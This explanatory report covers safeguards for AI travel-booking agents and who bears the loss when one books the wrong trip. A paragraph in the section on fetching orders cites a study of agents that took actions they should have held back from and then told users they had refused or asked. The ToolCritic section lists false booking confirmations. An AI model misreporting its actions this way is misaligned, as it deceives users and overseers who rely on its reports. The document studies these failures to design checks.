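| Clrf | 59.8 | 4.20 | 0.28 | 1.83 | 0.91 |

The question-heavy strategy cut wrong assumptions by about two thirds, but it more than doubled the length of the conversation and gave fewer right answers. A booking agent has an advantage over these models because most of its dangerous ambiguities involve places, dates, passengers or money. Code can test for those and require a question, so the model doesn't have to decide whether to ask.

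### Checking every offer against every condition

Once the offers arrive, ordinary code can compare each one with the stored values:

| Condition | What the code checks |
|---|---|
| Birmingham to San Jose | The outbound flights start at BHX and end at SJC |
| Out on 3 April | The first flight leaves on that date, local time |
| Back on 11 April | Return flights from SJC to BHX exist and leave on that date |
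| Two adults | The price covers two adults |
| Under £600 each | The currency is pounds and the total is below 1,200 |
| Non-stop if possible | Each direction has one segment with no stops inside it, or the offer ranks lower |

Comparing each offer with the traveler's conditions takes almost no time and needs no further requests. It catches ignored filters, a search that defaulted to one adult, prices in dollars when the traveler asked for another currency, and a missing return flight. If the reply lacks a field, such as the number of stops within a segment, the code should record that condition as unknown instead of passing the offer.

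Checking flights against the agent's stored values can't catch a value that was wrong from the start. If the traveller meant Birmingham, England, but the agent stored BHM, the code for Birmingham, Alabama, then flights from the Alabama airport pass. The check also can't test a condition that the agent never extracted from the request, or find a flight that the search service left out.

Liu and colleagues' results support using code here instead of relying on the model to notice the problem. In some of their tasks, the problem becomes apparent only partway through, in a tool's reply. In 74 percent of the failures on those tasks, the agent had already received that reply and carried on.

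An empty list needs a different check, because it contains nothing to compare. The agent should treat it as unexplained until it has ruled out a faulty query:

1. Search again without the optional filters. If offers appear, one of the filters emptied the list.
2. Try the same filter value on a route known to have non-stop flights, such as London to San Francisco. If that list is empty too, the service probably doesn't recognise the value.
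3. If the unfiltered search finds nothing either, try another date or another service.

After that, the agent can truthfully report that it found no non-stop flights on 3 April through the services it searched. Each empty result requires two or three extra searches, so a developer who pays for searches may prefer to save the result of the second step and reuse it for a day.

### Repricing with a tolerance

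Just before payment, the agent asks the seller for the current total and compares it with the one the traveller approved. A rule that stops at any change would interrupt people over pennies. *Pricing troubleshooting*, a Booking.com guide for companies that sell its hotel rooms, recommends a small buffer when authorising payment, because currency conversion and rounding can shift the amount. With a tolerance of £10, an approved total of £1,120 and a limit of £1,200, the agent could act as follows:

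| New total | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| £1,124 | Books |
| £1,150 | Asks the traveller to approve the new total |
| £1,280 | Asks, and explains that the trip now exceeds the limit |
| £560 | Stops, because the offer may now cover only one person |

The agent should compare each new total with the approved one, not with the last price it received. Otherwise, nine increases of £9 would each fall within the tolerance and together bring the total to £1,201.

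The protection also depends on what the seller does if the price changes after this check. In Booking.com's hotel process, a preview returns the final price and a token that lasts 15 minutes. If the price changes before the agent uses the token, the service refuses the order and the agent has to request a new preview. Travelport's flight service books at the new price by default and adds a warning. According to the hotel guide, a sold-out room can also remain in search results until a cache updates, and developers should remove it themselves. An agent that skips this step could choose the same unavailable room repeatedly.

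Repricing takes one request and a second or two. It catches an outdated fare but not a wrong departure airport, such as one in Alabama, because it confirms the current price of whatever trip the agent selected.

### Reading the trip back

A read-back repeats the trip's details to the traveller before the agent books. The details should come from the seller's latest reply, not from the agent's memory of the request. The agent should write dates with the weekday and the month in words. If a traveller wants to leave on 3 April and the flight leaves on 4 March, "3/4" can look right to them, while "Thursday 4 March" lets them notice that the weekday or the date is wrong.

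Dialogue researchers distinguish explicit from implicit confirmation. In an explicit confirmation, the system asks whether a value is right and waits for an answer, as in "You want to fly from Birmingham, England. Is that right?" In an implicit one, it states the value and moves on to the next question: "Flying from Birmingham, England. Would you prefer a morning or an evening flight?" The RavenClaw framework, which Bohus and Rudnicky used for their room-booking system, included both.

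An implicit confirmation saves a turn, but it treats silence as agreement, so the traveller has to interrupt to correct a mistake. It suits details that affect only the search. A purchase needs an explicit confirmation, because an agent that mentions the date and immediately pays leaves the traveller no time to object. Bohus and Rudnicky found that misunderstandings do the most damage. That is a reason to add a turn in which the traveller can reject a wrong detail, although they didn't compare the two types of confirmation in that work.

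Even an explicit confirmation works only if the traveller reads it. If half of travellers read the summary, and 80 percent of those notice a wrong date, it catches

$$0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$$

or 40 percent of wrong dates. These are invented figures, but they show why the wording of the summary can't fix everything. Asking for approval at every step may make things worse, since the request that matters then looks like all the others. An agent could instead point out the values it guessed, or ask a question that "yes" doesn't answer, such as "Which San Jose, California or Costa Rica?"

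The fare may also change while a careful traveller is reading. If the traveller replies after twenty minutes, the agent should reprice again.

### Spending limits and signed instructions

For an agent that buys while the traveller is away, the simplest protection is a spending limit enforced by the payment service. A £1,200 limit stops the agent from paying £1,280. If the limit applies to each purchase, it doesn't stop a duplicate order, because two orders of £1,120 each fall below it. A total budget of £1,200 would block the second order. Neither limit stops a wrong booking that is cheaper than the right one, such as a one-way ticket for one person.

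The Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, goes further by attaching signed proof of what the user approved. Google announced it in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets authentication standards. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, each purchase uses two signed documents. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the seller. A Payment Mandate covers the payment and goes to the companies that handle it.

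If the user is present, a purchase works like this:

1. The seller prepares the checkout, with the items and the price, and signs it.
2. An approval screen shows the details to the user. This screen must run on ordinary code, not a language model.
3. The user approves, for example with a fingerprint, and the screen's software signs the mandates.
4. The seller checks that the approval belongs to this checkout by comparing hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from the data, and it changes if any detail changes.

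This prevents an agent from getting approval for one flight and buying another. If the seller's checkout includes the airports and dates, the approval screen also shows the user those details from the seller's data.

If the user will be away, AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* requires the agent to repeat back what it thinks it should buy. The user then signs a set of conditions, and the seller's code checks the final purchase against them. The conditions in the *Payment Mandate* include a price range, a total budget and a list of permitted payees. The *Checkout Mandate* defines only two conditions, the permitted sellers and items.

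A list of permitted items works for shoes with a catalogue number, but it doesn't work well for "any flight to San Jose on 3 April under £600", because flight offers get new identifiers with each search. AP2 lets developers define further conditions, so they could add conditions for airports and dates.

AP2 also recommends that these instructions expire as soon as the task allows, and a sample in its documentation expires after one hour. A fare watch would need longer, but an expiry date would still stop a forgotten watch from buying the trip again months later.

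These checks don't show that the traveller wanted this trip. Suppose the traveller means Birmingham in England, but the agent chooses Birmingham, Alabama. The airline signs a checkout for a flight from BHM, the approval screen displays it correctly, and the traveller taps "approve" without reading. Every signature is valid and every hash matches. AP2 explicitly excludes how the agent interprets what the user wants. If the traveller signs conditions in advance, the agent writes those conditions too, so a misreading becomes part of the instruction that the seller checks.

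An earlier version of AP2 lists a similar case, in which the agent picks blue shoes instead of red and the user approves the cart, so the signed record shows the wrong item. That version also lets a seller bring the user back when a request is unclear, for instance to choose between three sets of concert seats. But an airline that receives a clear request for a flight from Alabama has no reason to ask the user for clarification.

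EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for card payments, is also developing a way for the parties to a payment to see what the consumer authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), FIDO's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, calls for human authorisation and limits that others can verify cryptographically. Such systems can prove what a person authorised, but that person still has to notice any mistake.

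### Fetching the order after booking

When a booking reference arrives, the agent can fetch the order from the seller and compare it with a saved copy of what the traveller approved. The comparison should cover names, airports, dates, the number of travellers, the total price and the ticket numbers. Listing the traveller's other recent orders also exposes duplicates that an idempotency key didn't prevent. AP2's receipt includes a reference to the order but has no field for a ticket number, so the agent still has to check the order for one.

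An agent may need to check an order more than once. A new order can take a couple of hours to appear at Duffel, so an agent that finds nothing should check again later instead of rebooking. Another check before the free cancellation period ends leaves time to undo a mistake at little cost. A later check can reveal a schedule change or a cancellation, including one by an airline that has banned agents, as United has. Each check takes one request and no search. It catches any difference between the order and the approved trip, but it will miss a wrong date that the traveller approved.

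The evidence for checking records is stronger than for most of these safeguards. Checking them made a large difference in *Experience Rot*. Liu and colleagues also found 115 runs in which an agent took an action it should have held back from, then told the user that it had refused or needed to ask. A grader who read only the final message would have believed the agent every time, but comparing the message with the log of tool calls exposed 98 of the 115 cases.

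### Test queries and trends

A developer can also test the services regularly instead of waiting for a traveller to hit a fault. For example, a non-stop search on a route that also has connecting flights should return only offers with one segment per direction. Running the comparison by Li and colleagues once a week would also detect a service that has started to ignore a value, and it needs only three calls each time. The expected answers need occasional updates because airlines add and drop routes.

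Counting two events in real use can reveal faults that the tests don't cover: searches that return nothing, and prices that change between the search and payment. Suppose 4 percent of an agent's searches normally come back empty. In a day with 1,000 searches, the expected number is 40, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{1000 \times 0.04 \times 0.96} \approx 6.2$$

If about 40 of every 1,000 searches normally come back empty, a rise to 70 probably means something has broken. But a fault that affects few travellers can be hard to see in the total. If ten of the 1,000 searches are for premium economy and the service stops recognising that cabin's name, the total rises only to about 50, which could be chance. The developer should therefore count empty results separately for each service and filter, which would show that all ten premium economy searches had failed.

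Counts of empty results won't reveal an ignored filter, because the search still returns flights. To detect one, the developer can track how many offers fail the check against the traveller's conditions. A sudden rise in connecting flights among "non-stop" results suggests that the fault is in the service. None of these counts will reveal that the agent misreads British dates, because the searches and orders look normal.

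### Can a second model catch the mistakes?

Another option is to have a separate model review each step of the conversation. Hamad, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *ToolCritic*, trained one to look for eight types of error:

| Error | Example in flight booking |
|---|---|
| Wrong tool | The agent searches for hotels instead of flights |
| Premature call | It searches before the traveller has given a date |
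| Wrong required value | It searches from the wrong city |
| Wrong optional value | It adds a non-stop filter that nobody requested |
| False confirmation | It reports a booking without calling the booking tool |
| Hesitation | It has every detail but asks about hotels instead of searching |
| Invented information | It quotes a fare without searching |
| Misread result | It reports that a successful booking failed |

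The researchers started with correct conversations from the Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset, in which an assistant uses tools to book buses, flights and other services. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet insert one error into each of 2,400 conversations, 300 for each of eight error types, and explain how to spot it. They added 2,400 conversations without errors and used 3,600 of the combined set to train ToolCritic, which is based on the small open model Llama 3.1 8B. On conversations held back for testing, ToolCritic found about 90 percent of the inserted errors, and about 80 percent of its alerts were correct.

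They then had ToolCritic check three assistants that were making their own mistakes. When it flagged a response, the assistant got one chance to revise it before the user saw it. The table gives the percentage of conversations in which the assistant made every necessary tool call and no unnecessary calls with real-world effects, such as a booking.

| Assistant | No review | Reviewed itself | Told only the error type | Given ToolCritic's full explanation |
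|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 14.2 | 16.6 | 20.0 | 27.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 7.4 | 6.3 | 8.2 | 10.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.5 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 10.2 |

Claude's score rose by 13.7 percentage points, and its rate of incorrect actions fell from 55.7 to 46.3 percent. The Llama result is unreliable because its two runs differed by as much as the average. Reviewing its own work helped Claude slightly and made the other two assistants worse, which suggests that an outside check helps more than telling an agent to check its own work. The best combination still failed in 72 percent of conversations. All three assistants are long out of date, so a current one would start from a higher score and might gain less.

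Hamad and colleagues also inspected Claude's revisions in 100 conversations by hand. With full explanations, the revision corrected a wrong response in 27 percent of the cases they judged and improved an already correct one in another 27 percent. It made no difference in 29 percent and introduced an error in 7 percent. In 11 percent, ToolCritic missed an error. These percentages are consistent with a sample of only 45 cases.

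The setup was also easier than real use. The researchers gave the assistant the correct conversation history at each turn, so an early mistake couldn't affect later turns. ToolCritic's training had covered the tools, and Hamad and colleagues don't claim that it works with new ones. ToolCritic adds one model call to every turn, and a second when it finds an error.

A reviewer of this kind could catch an agent describing a connecting flight as non-stop, because the conversation includes the search results. It couldn't tell that the user meant Birmingham, England, unless something in the conversation made that clear.

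Reviewers can also miss an obvious error. In one of Hamad and colleagues' own examples, a user wants a bus from Vancouver to Seattle, but the assistant searches for one from Seattle to Vancouver and adds a filter for no transfers. The explanation mentions the filter but not the reversed direction. A line of code that compares the origin the user requested with the one the assistant searched would have caught the error.

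Kim, Nam and colleagues (2026) use an outside model earlier, before the agent acts, to detect requests that are ambiguous or that the agent's tools can't handle. If the model finds one, it inserts a recovery plan into the agent's reasoning. They report that this substantially improved success on modified airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, without any change to the agent. One of their categories is a supported action with an unsupported option, which fits "non-stop if possible" well. In such cases, the plan is to explain the limitation, suggest alternatives and pass the customer to a person if necessary. That is better than dropping the preference without telling the customer, but it requires a company to have staff available.

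### The Birmingham request against the checks

The table applies the main checks to the example request, which has a budget of £1,200 in total. "Trend" means that a check can reveal the problem over many bookings but won't prevent it in this one. A dash means that the check doesn't catch the problem.

| Failure | Settle values | Check offers | Reprice | Read back | Budget | Fetch order | Monitor |
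|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent takes 3/4 as 4 March | If it asks | – | – | If read | – | – | – |
| It chooses Birmingham, Alabama | If it asks | – | – | If read | – | – | – |
| It forgets the non-stop preference | – | – | – | If read | – | – | – |
| The query omits the return date | – | Yes | – | If read | – | – | Trend |
| The service searches for one adult | – | Yes | – | If read | – | – | Trend |
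| The service ignores the non-stop filter | – | Yes | – | If read | – | – | Trend |
| An unrecognised filter empties the list | – | Yes | – | – | – | – | Trend |
| The £560 fare has risen to £640 | – | – | Yes | If read | Yes | – | Trend |
| A lost reply leads to a second order | – | – | – | – | Yes | Yes | Trend |
| A reference exists but no ticket | – | – | – | – | – | Yes | Trend |
| The airline cancels the booking later | – | – | – | – | – | If repeated | Trend |
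| The service omits the cheapest airline | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |

Software can catch most of the failures that arise after the agent has understood the request. The top three rows depend on the agent asking or the traveller reading. If the agent asks about Birmingham 60 percent of the time, and the traveller notices the wrong city in 70 percent of read-backs, the share of such mistakes that gets through is

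$$0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.12$$

or 12 percent, if the two checks fail independently. They may not, since a traveller who is in a hurry is likely to skim both the question and the summary.

The failure in the bottom row has no safeguard, because the agent has nothing to compare when a flight is missing from the reply. A second search can help if it uses a service that covers different airlines.

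## Who bears the loss when an agent books the wrong trip?

No set of checks catches every wrong booking, and somebody has to pay for the ones that get through. Suppose an agent buys the Birmingham travellers two non-refundable tickets to San José, Costa Rica, for £1,120 on a Friday evening. They notice on Sunday evening, when the flights they wanted to California have risen to £1,240. The trip now costs them £2,360 instead of £1,120, so they lose £1,240 unless they can recover some of it.

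Their chances depend largely on who runs the agent:

| Who runs the agent | Whom the travellers would claim from | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The airline | The airline | They may have approved a screen that named Costa Rica |
| An online agency | The agency | Its terms may rule out refunds |
| The travellers, who gave a general assistant their card | The assistant's maker | The airline sold exactly what the order asked for, and the maker's terms may limit what it owes |

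### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known ruling on an airline's own software concerns a chatbot that gave wrong advice but booked nothing. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. A link in the reply led to a page that said customers could not apply after travelling. Moffatt bought two full-price one-way tickets between Vancouver and Toronto and applied for the reduction, but the airline refused it.

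Rivers (2024) decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* for British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" because it treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity. The decision held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

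The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation, which required Moffatt to show that the airline owed a duty of care and carelessly gave misleading information, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money. Air Canada replied that the correct rule was elsewhere on the site, but Rivers saw no reason why customers should check one page against another. The award was C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. The fares and taxes listed in the decision add up to a loss of C$670.88, but two arithmetic errors each lowered the damages by C$10.

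The same reasoning would make it hard for an airline to deny responsibility if an agent on its website confused two cities. But Moffatt chose and bought the flights, so the tribunal did not have to consider whether a customer is bound by a purchase that a program made.

The decision is also a weak precedent. Business Law Today points out that it didn't come from a court, and the legal scholar Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem only superficially. Rivers decided the case from documents, without a hearing, and Air Canada gave no evidence about how its chatbot worked. The airline also relied on its contract terms but never filed the relevant part, and an airline that did might get a different result.

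### Mistakes the customer could have corrected

Section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, covers people who make a mistake while dealing with a seller's software. Arizona's version is the Arizona Legislature's *Effect of change or error*. An individual can undo the effect of their own error if the seller's "electronic agent" gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. They must notify the seller promptly after learning of the error and return what they received without having benefited from it. The time runs from discovery, so noticing the error days later wouldn't by itself be too late. The seller's terms can't remove this right.

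But the right covers only the customer's own errors. If the seller's program makes the mistake, the Act's official comments leave the matter mainly to the contract and the ordinary law of mistake. Here the travellers typed "San Jose" without a country and the agent picked the wrong city, so each side could blame the other.

A confirmation screen protects the seller as well as the traveller because, according to the comments, it also ends the traveller's right under section 10. If the airline's agent displayed "San José, Costa Rica" and the travellers tapped "approve" without reading it, section 10 gives them no remedy.

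Travellers from England could use section 10 only if a US state's law governed the purchase. The EU's E-Commerce Directive of 2000, which has a similar aim, requires online sellers to give consumers a way to find and correct input errors before ordering. When the UK adopted this duty in 2002, it also let customers rescind the contract if the seller hadn't provided a way to do so, unless a court ordered otherwise.

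These rules may not cover a chat with an agent, because the directive exempts contracts made entirely by email or "equivalent individual communications". The drafters were presumably thinking of people writing to each other, but an airline could argue that a chat with an agent qualifies.

### Cancelling within 24 hours

The US has a simpler remedy for travellers who notice the mistake quickly. If a customer books at least a week before departure, the airline must either hold the reservation at the quoted fare for 24 hours without payment or let the customer cancel without penalty within 24 hours. The eCFR's *Customer Service Plan* shows that the rule was still in the federal regulations on 9 July 2026, a week after the government published an amendment to the same section. Cozen O'Connor's *DOT Signals Deregulatory Shift for Aviation Consumer Protection* (2026), a law firm's review of that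 month's changes, describes plans to narrow refunds for cancelled flights but mentions no plans to change the 24-hour rule.

The airline chooses which of the two options to offer. If it offers only the hold, the customer loses the protection when an agent pays immediately. According to the Department of Transportation's *Buying a Ticket*, airlines don't have to change a date or correct a misspelled name free of charge, so the customer may have to cancel and buy again at the current fare. Under the department's *Guidance on the 24-hour reservation requirement*, an airline can also refuse to cancel only one direction of a round trip if the price depended on buying both.

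The Birmingham travellers noticed after 48 hours, so the rule can't help them. It might not have helped on Saturday either. It covers foreign airlines that fly to, from or within the United States, but it may not apply to a trip that doesn't stop in the US, such as a European airline's route to Costa Rica through Madrid. By choosing the wrong country, the agent may have removed the travellers' right to cancel.

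### When an agency's agent makes the mistake

The 24-hour rule doesn't apply to tickets bought through online agencies or other travel agents. A US agency can often cancel a new ticket anyway, as Mark Pestronk explains in a Travel Weekly legal column. The rules of ARC, which handles ticket payments between US agencies and airlines, let an agency void a ticket until 11:59 pm on the next business day. For a ticket issued on a Friday, the deadline is Monday night, so a US agency could still undo the Costa Rica booking on Sunday evening. If the travellers had booked on a Tuesday and noticed on Thursday, they would have been too late.

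But the agency has no legal duty to void the ticket, and Pestronk writes that many online agencies have no-refund terms. Federal rules require an agency that charged the card to refund some tickets, but the eCFR ties this duty to flights that were cancelled or significantly delayed or changed. The duty therefore doesn't apply if the flight to Costa Rica runs as scheduled.

It can be hard even to tell who made the mistake. In *Surprise! She booked the wrong date for her husband's flight*, Elliott describes a customer, Patricia Alexander, whose husband and son tried to fly home from Las Vegas two days before the date on their tickets. New tickets cost $996. Alexander blamed a glitch, but her earlier email to the agency said she had chosen the wrong date herself and an employee had promised to fix it. The agency replied that it had only issued the tickets for another website, and it didn't answer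 Elliott's team.

With an automated agent, a log of the conversation could show who chose the date. But the company normally keeps that log, so a traveller who expects a dispute should save a copy.

EU law is stricter about package holidays. Article 21 of the Package Travel Directive, as revised by the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2026/1024* (2026), makes a trader liable for errors caused by technical defects in its booking system and, if it agreed to arrange a package, for errors made during the booking process. The article's second paragraph, which the revision doesn't change, excludes errors that are the traveller's fault. The revision entered into force on 28 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Package travel* (2026), but member states don't have to apply it until 29 March 2029. Until then, national laws are still based on the 2015 version, which has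 much the same rule for packages.

A package combines at least two types of travel service, so a return flight alone isn't one. If an agency's agent sold an EU traveller flights to Costa Rica and a hotel there in one purchase, Article 21 would fit the mistake well. But a traveller whose own assistant bought the flights on one website and the hotel on another might have no package. The directive covers some linked bookings on separate sites, but only if the first seller passes the traveller's details to the second, and here the assistant would supply them to both.

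### When the traveller's own agent pressed the button

Suppose the travellers' own assistant bought the tickets on the airline's website. The airline received a valid order for two seats to Costa Rica and filled it. Under the US Act, a program can form a contract even if no person reviewed what it did, and the actions of a person's electronic tools count as that person's own. Section 10 lets people undo errors they make when dealing with someone else's electronic agent, so it doesn't cover a mistake made by their own agent.

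The Act's comments describe a close parallel, in which a buyer orders 100 widgets but the buyer's own computer system changes the order to 1,000. If the buyer and seller had agreed on a security procedure that would have detected the change, and only one of them used it, that party can avoid being bound by the changed order. Signed purchase instructions might count as such a procedure. Otherwise, the outcome depends on the contract and the law of mistake. A mistaken buyer has a better case if the seller had reason to know of the error, but an airline has no reason to suspect an ordinary order for Costa Rica.

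Courts have said little about agents that act for a user. The closest appeal ruling, in August 2026, concerned anti-hacking law rather than a mistaken purchase. Amazon wanted to stop an assistant built by the AI company Perplexity from shopping on its site, arguing that the assistant's actions were Perplexity's because Perplexity's servers directed it. Perplexity replied that the software had no intent apart from its user's. Smith (2026) wrote for the federal appeals court in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* that the user, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers, and that the assistant was a tool, not a person, under the statute. The court lifted a preliminary order against Perplexity and sent the case back.

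Perplexity's argument that an assistant has no intent of its own could hurt users in a dispute over a wrong purchase, because the assistant's maker can then argue that the user bought the tickets to Costa Rica. But a court could accept that the user made the purchase and still hold the maker responsible for selling a faulty tool. Smith didn't decide that question and noted that there was "little to no existing caselaw" on responsibility for AI agents. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) also stresses that the court was deciding a new question on the facts before it.

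Treating the assistant as a tool could help a traveller who notices the wrong booking within a day. The Department of Transportation excludes tickets bought through "other third-party agents" from its 24-hour cancellation rule. If the assistant is only a tool, the traveller bought directly from the airline and can still cancel, but if it counts as a third-party agent, the traveller may lose that right. An airline that has banned outside agents, as United has, may also cancel the booking itself.

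A claim against the assistant's maker would probably start with the terms of service. Software companies commonly use these to limit what they owe for errors, although consumer law restricts how far they can go. The claim is stronger if the maker promised a safeguard that failed, as in Operator's egg order.

### Disputing the card payment

The rules for US cards differ between debit and credit. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that a debit payment is presumed authorised if the customer gave the agent their payment credentials, even if the agent went beyond what the customer intended. A credit card payment is authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Goodwin thinks this arguably also covers an agent that exceeds its instructions.

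The major card networks promise that customers pay nothing for unauthorised transactions, which doesn't help if the agent's payment counts as authorised. Credit card law also lets customers dispute some purchases they did authorise, but a complaint about what the seller supplied is difficult when the airline supplied the exact flights ordered.

American Express has promised to cover erroneous purchases by agents registered on its network, according to *Chargebacks911 Warns AI Agents Are Creating a New Era of Dispute Risk*, a payment-dispute company's announcement published by Financial IT. Because the promise covers errors, the customer may not have to prove that the payment was unauthorised. It would cover a ticket to the wrong San Jose only if the agent were registered and the mistake met American Express's definition of an error.

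The bank also has to work out what the customer asked for. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a report from a banking conference, notes that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. In the Costa Rica case, the bank would see a £1,120 payment to an airline, which would look the same whichever San Jose the travellers wanted.

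### Who should pay?

The industry hasn't settled who bears the loss. According to TSG's *Agentic AI Raises Liability Issues*, Mike Lozanoff, who runs merchant services at JPMorgan Chase, said it wasn't clear who would have to fix an agent's unwanted purchase. The Consumer Bankers Association wants companies and policymakers to clarify responsibilities but doesn't call for immediate new regulation. NCLC (2026), a consumer group, has asked Congress to make sure consumers remain protected when agents act for them.

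The case for making users pay is that they chose the agent, gave it their card, and only they know which trip they wanted. They would also have less reason to read the confirmation if someone else always covered the loss. But users can't inspect how an agent works, and many use one to avoid supervising a booking.

At the conference that PYMNTS covered, an enforcement attorney from New York argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. The provider can fix a fault for every user at once, for instance by adding the question "Which San Jose?" to the booking process. It can also spread the cost across all bookings. If one booking in 1,000 goes wrong and the average loss is £500 (both invented figures), covering every loss would cost 50p per booking.

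That rule would be hard to apply when the instruction was unclear. An agent that books a flight to Costa Rica for someone who typed "San Jose" has arguably followed its instructions. Some users might also blame the agent when they had only changed their minds. And the agent's maker may have little control over a search service that ignores the non-stop filter, although the maker can check the results.

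Sellers never see the original request, so they have a good reason to refuse responsibility for other companies' agents. But an airline can often undo a mistake cheaply if it hears early. In December it has almost four months to resell two April seats, so a refund two days after booking would probably cost it much less than the £1,120 the travellers would otherwise lose. If airlines had to refund every claimed agent error, though, more of them might ban agents.

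When an agent books a trip to the wrong San Jose, the travellers' strongest case is against whichever company runs the agent, because it could have prevented the mistake by having the agent ask which city they meant. That case is weaker if the agent clearly displayed "San José, Costa Rica" and the travellers approved it.
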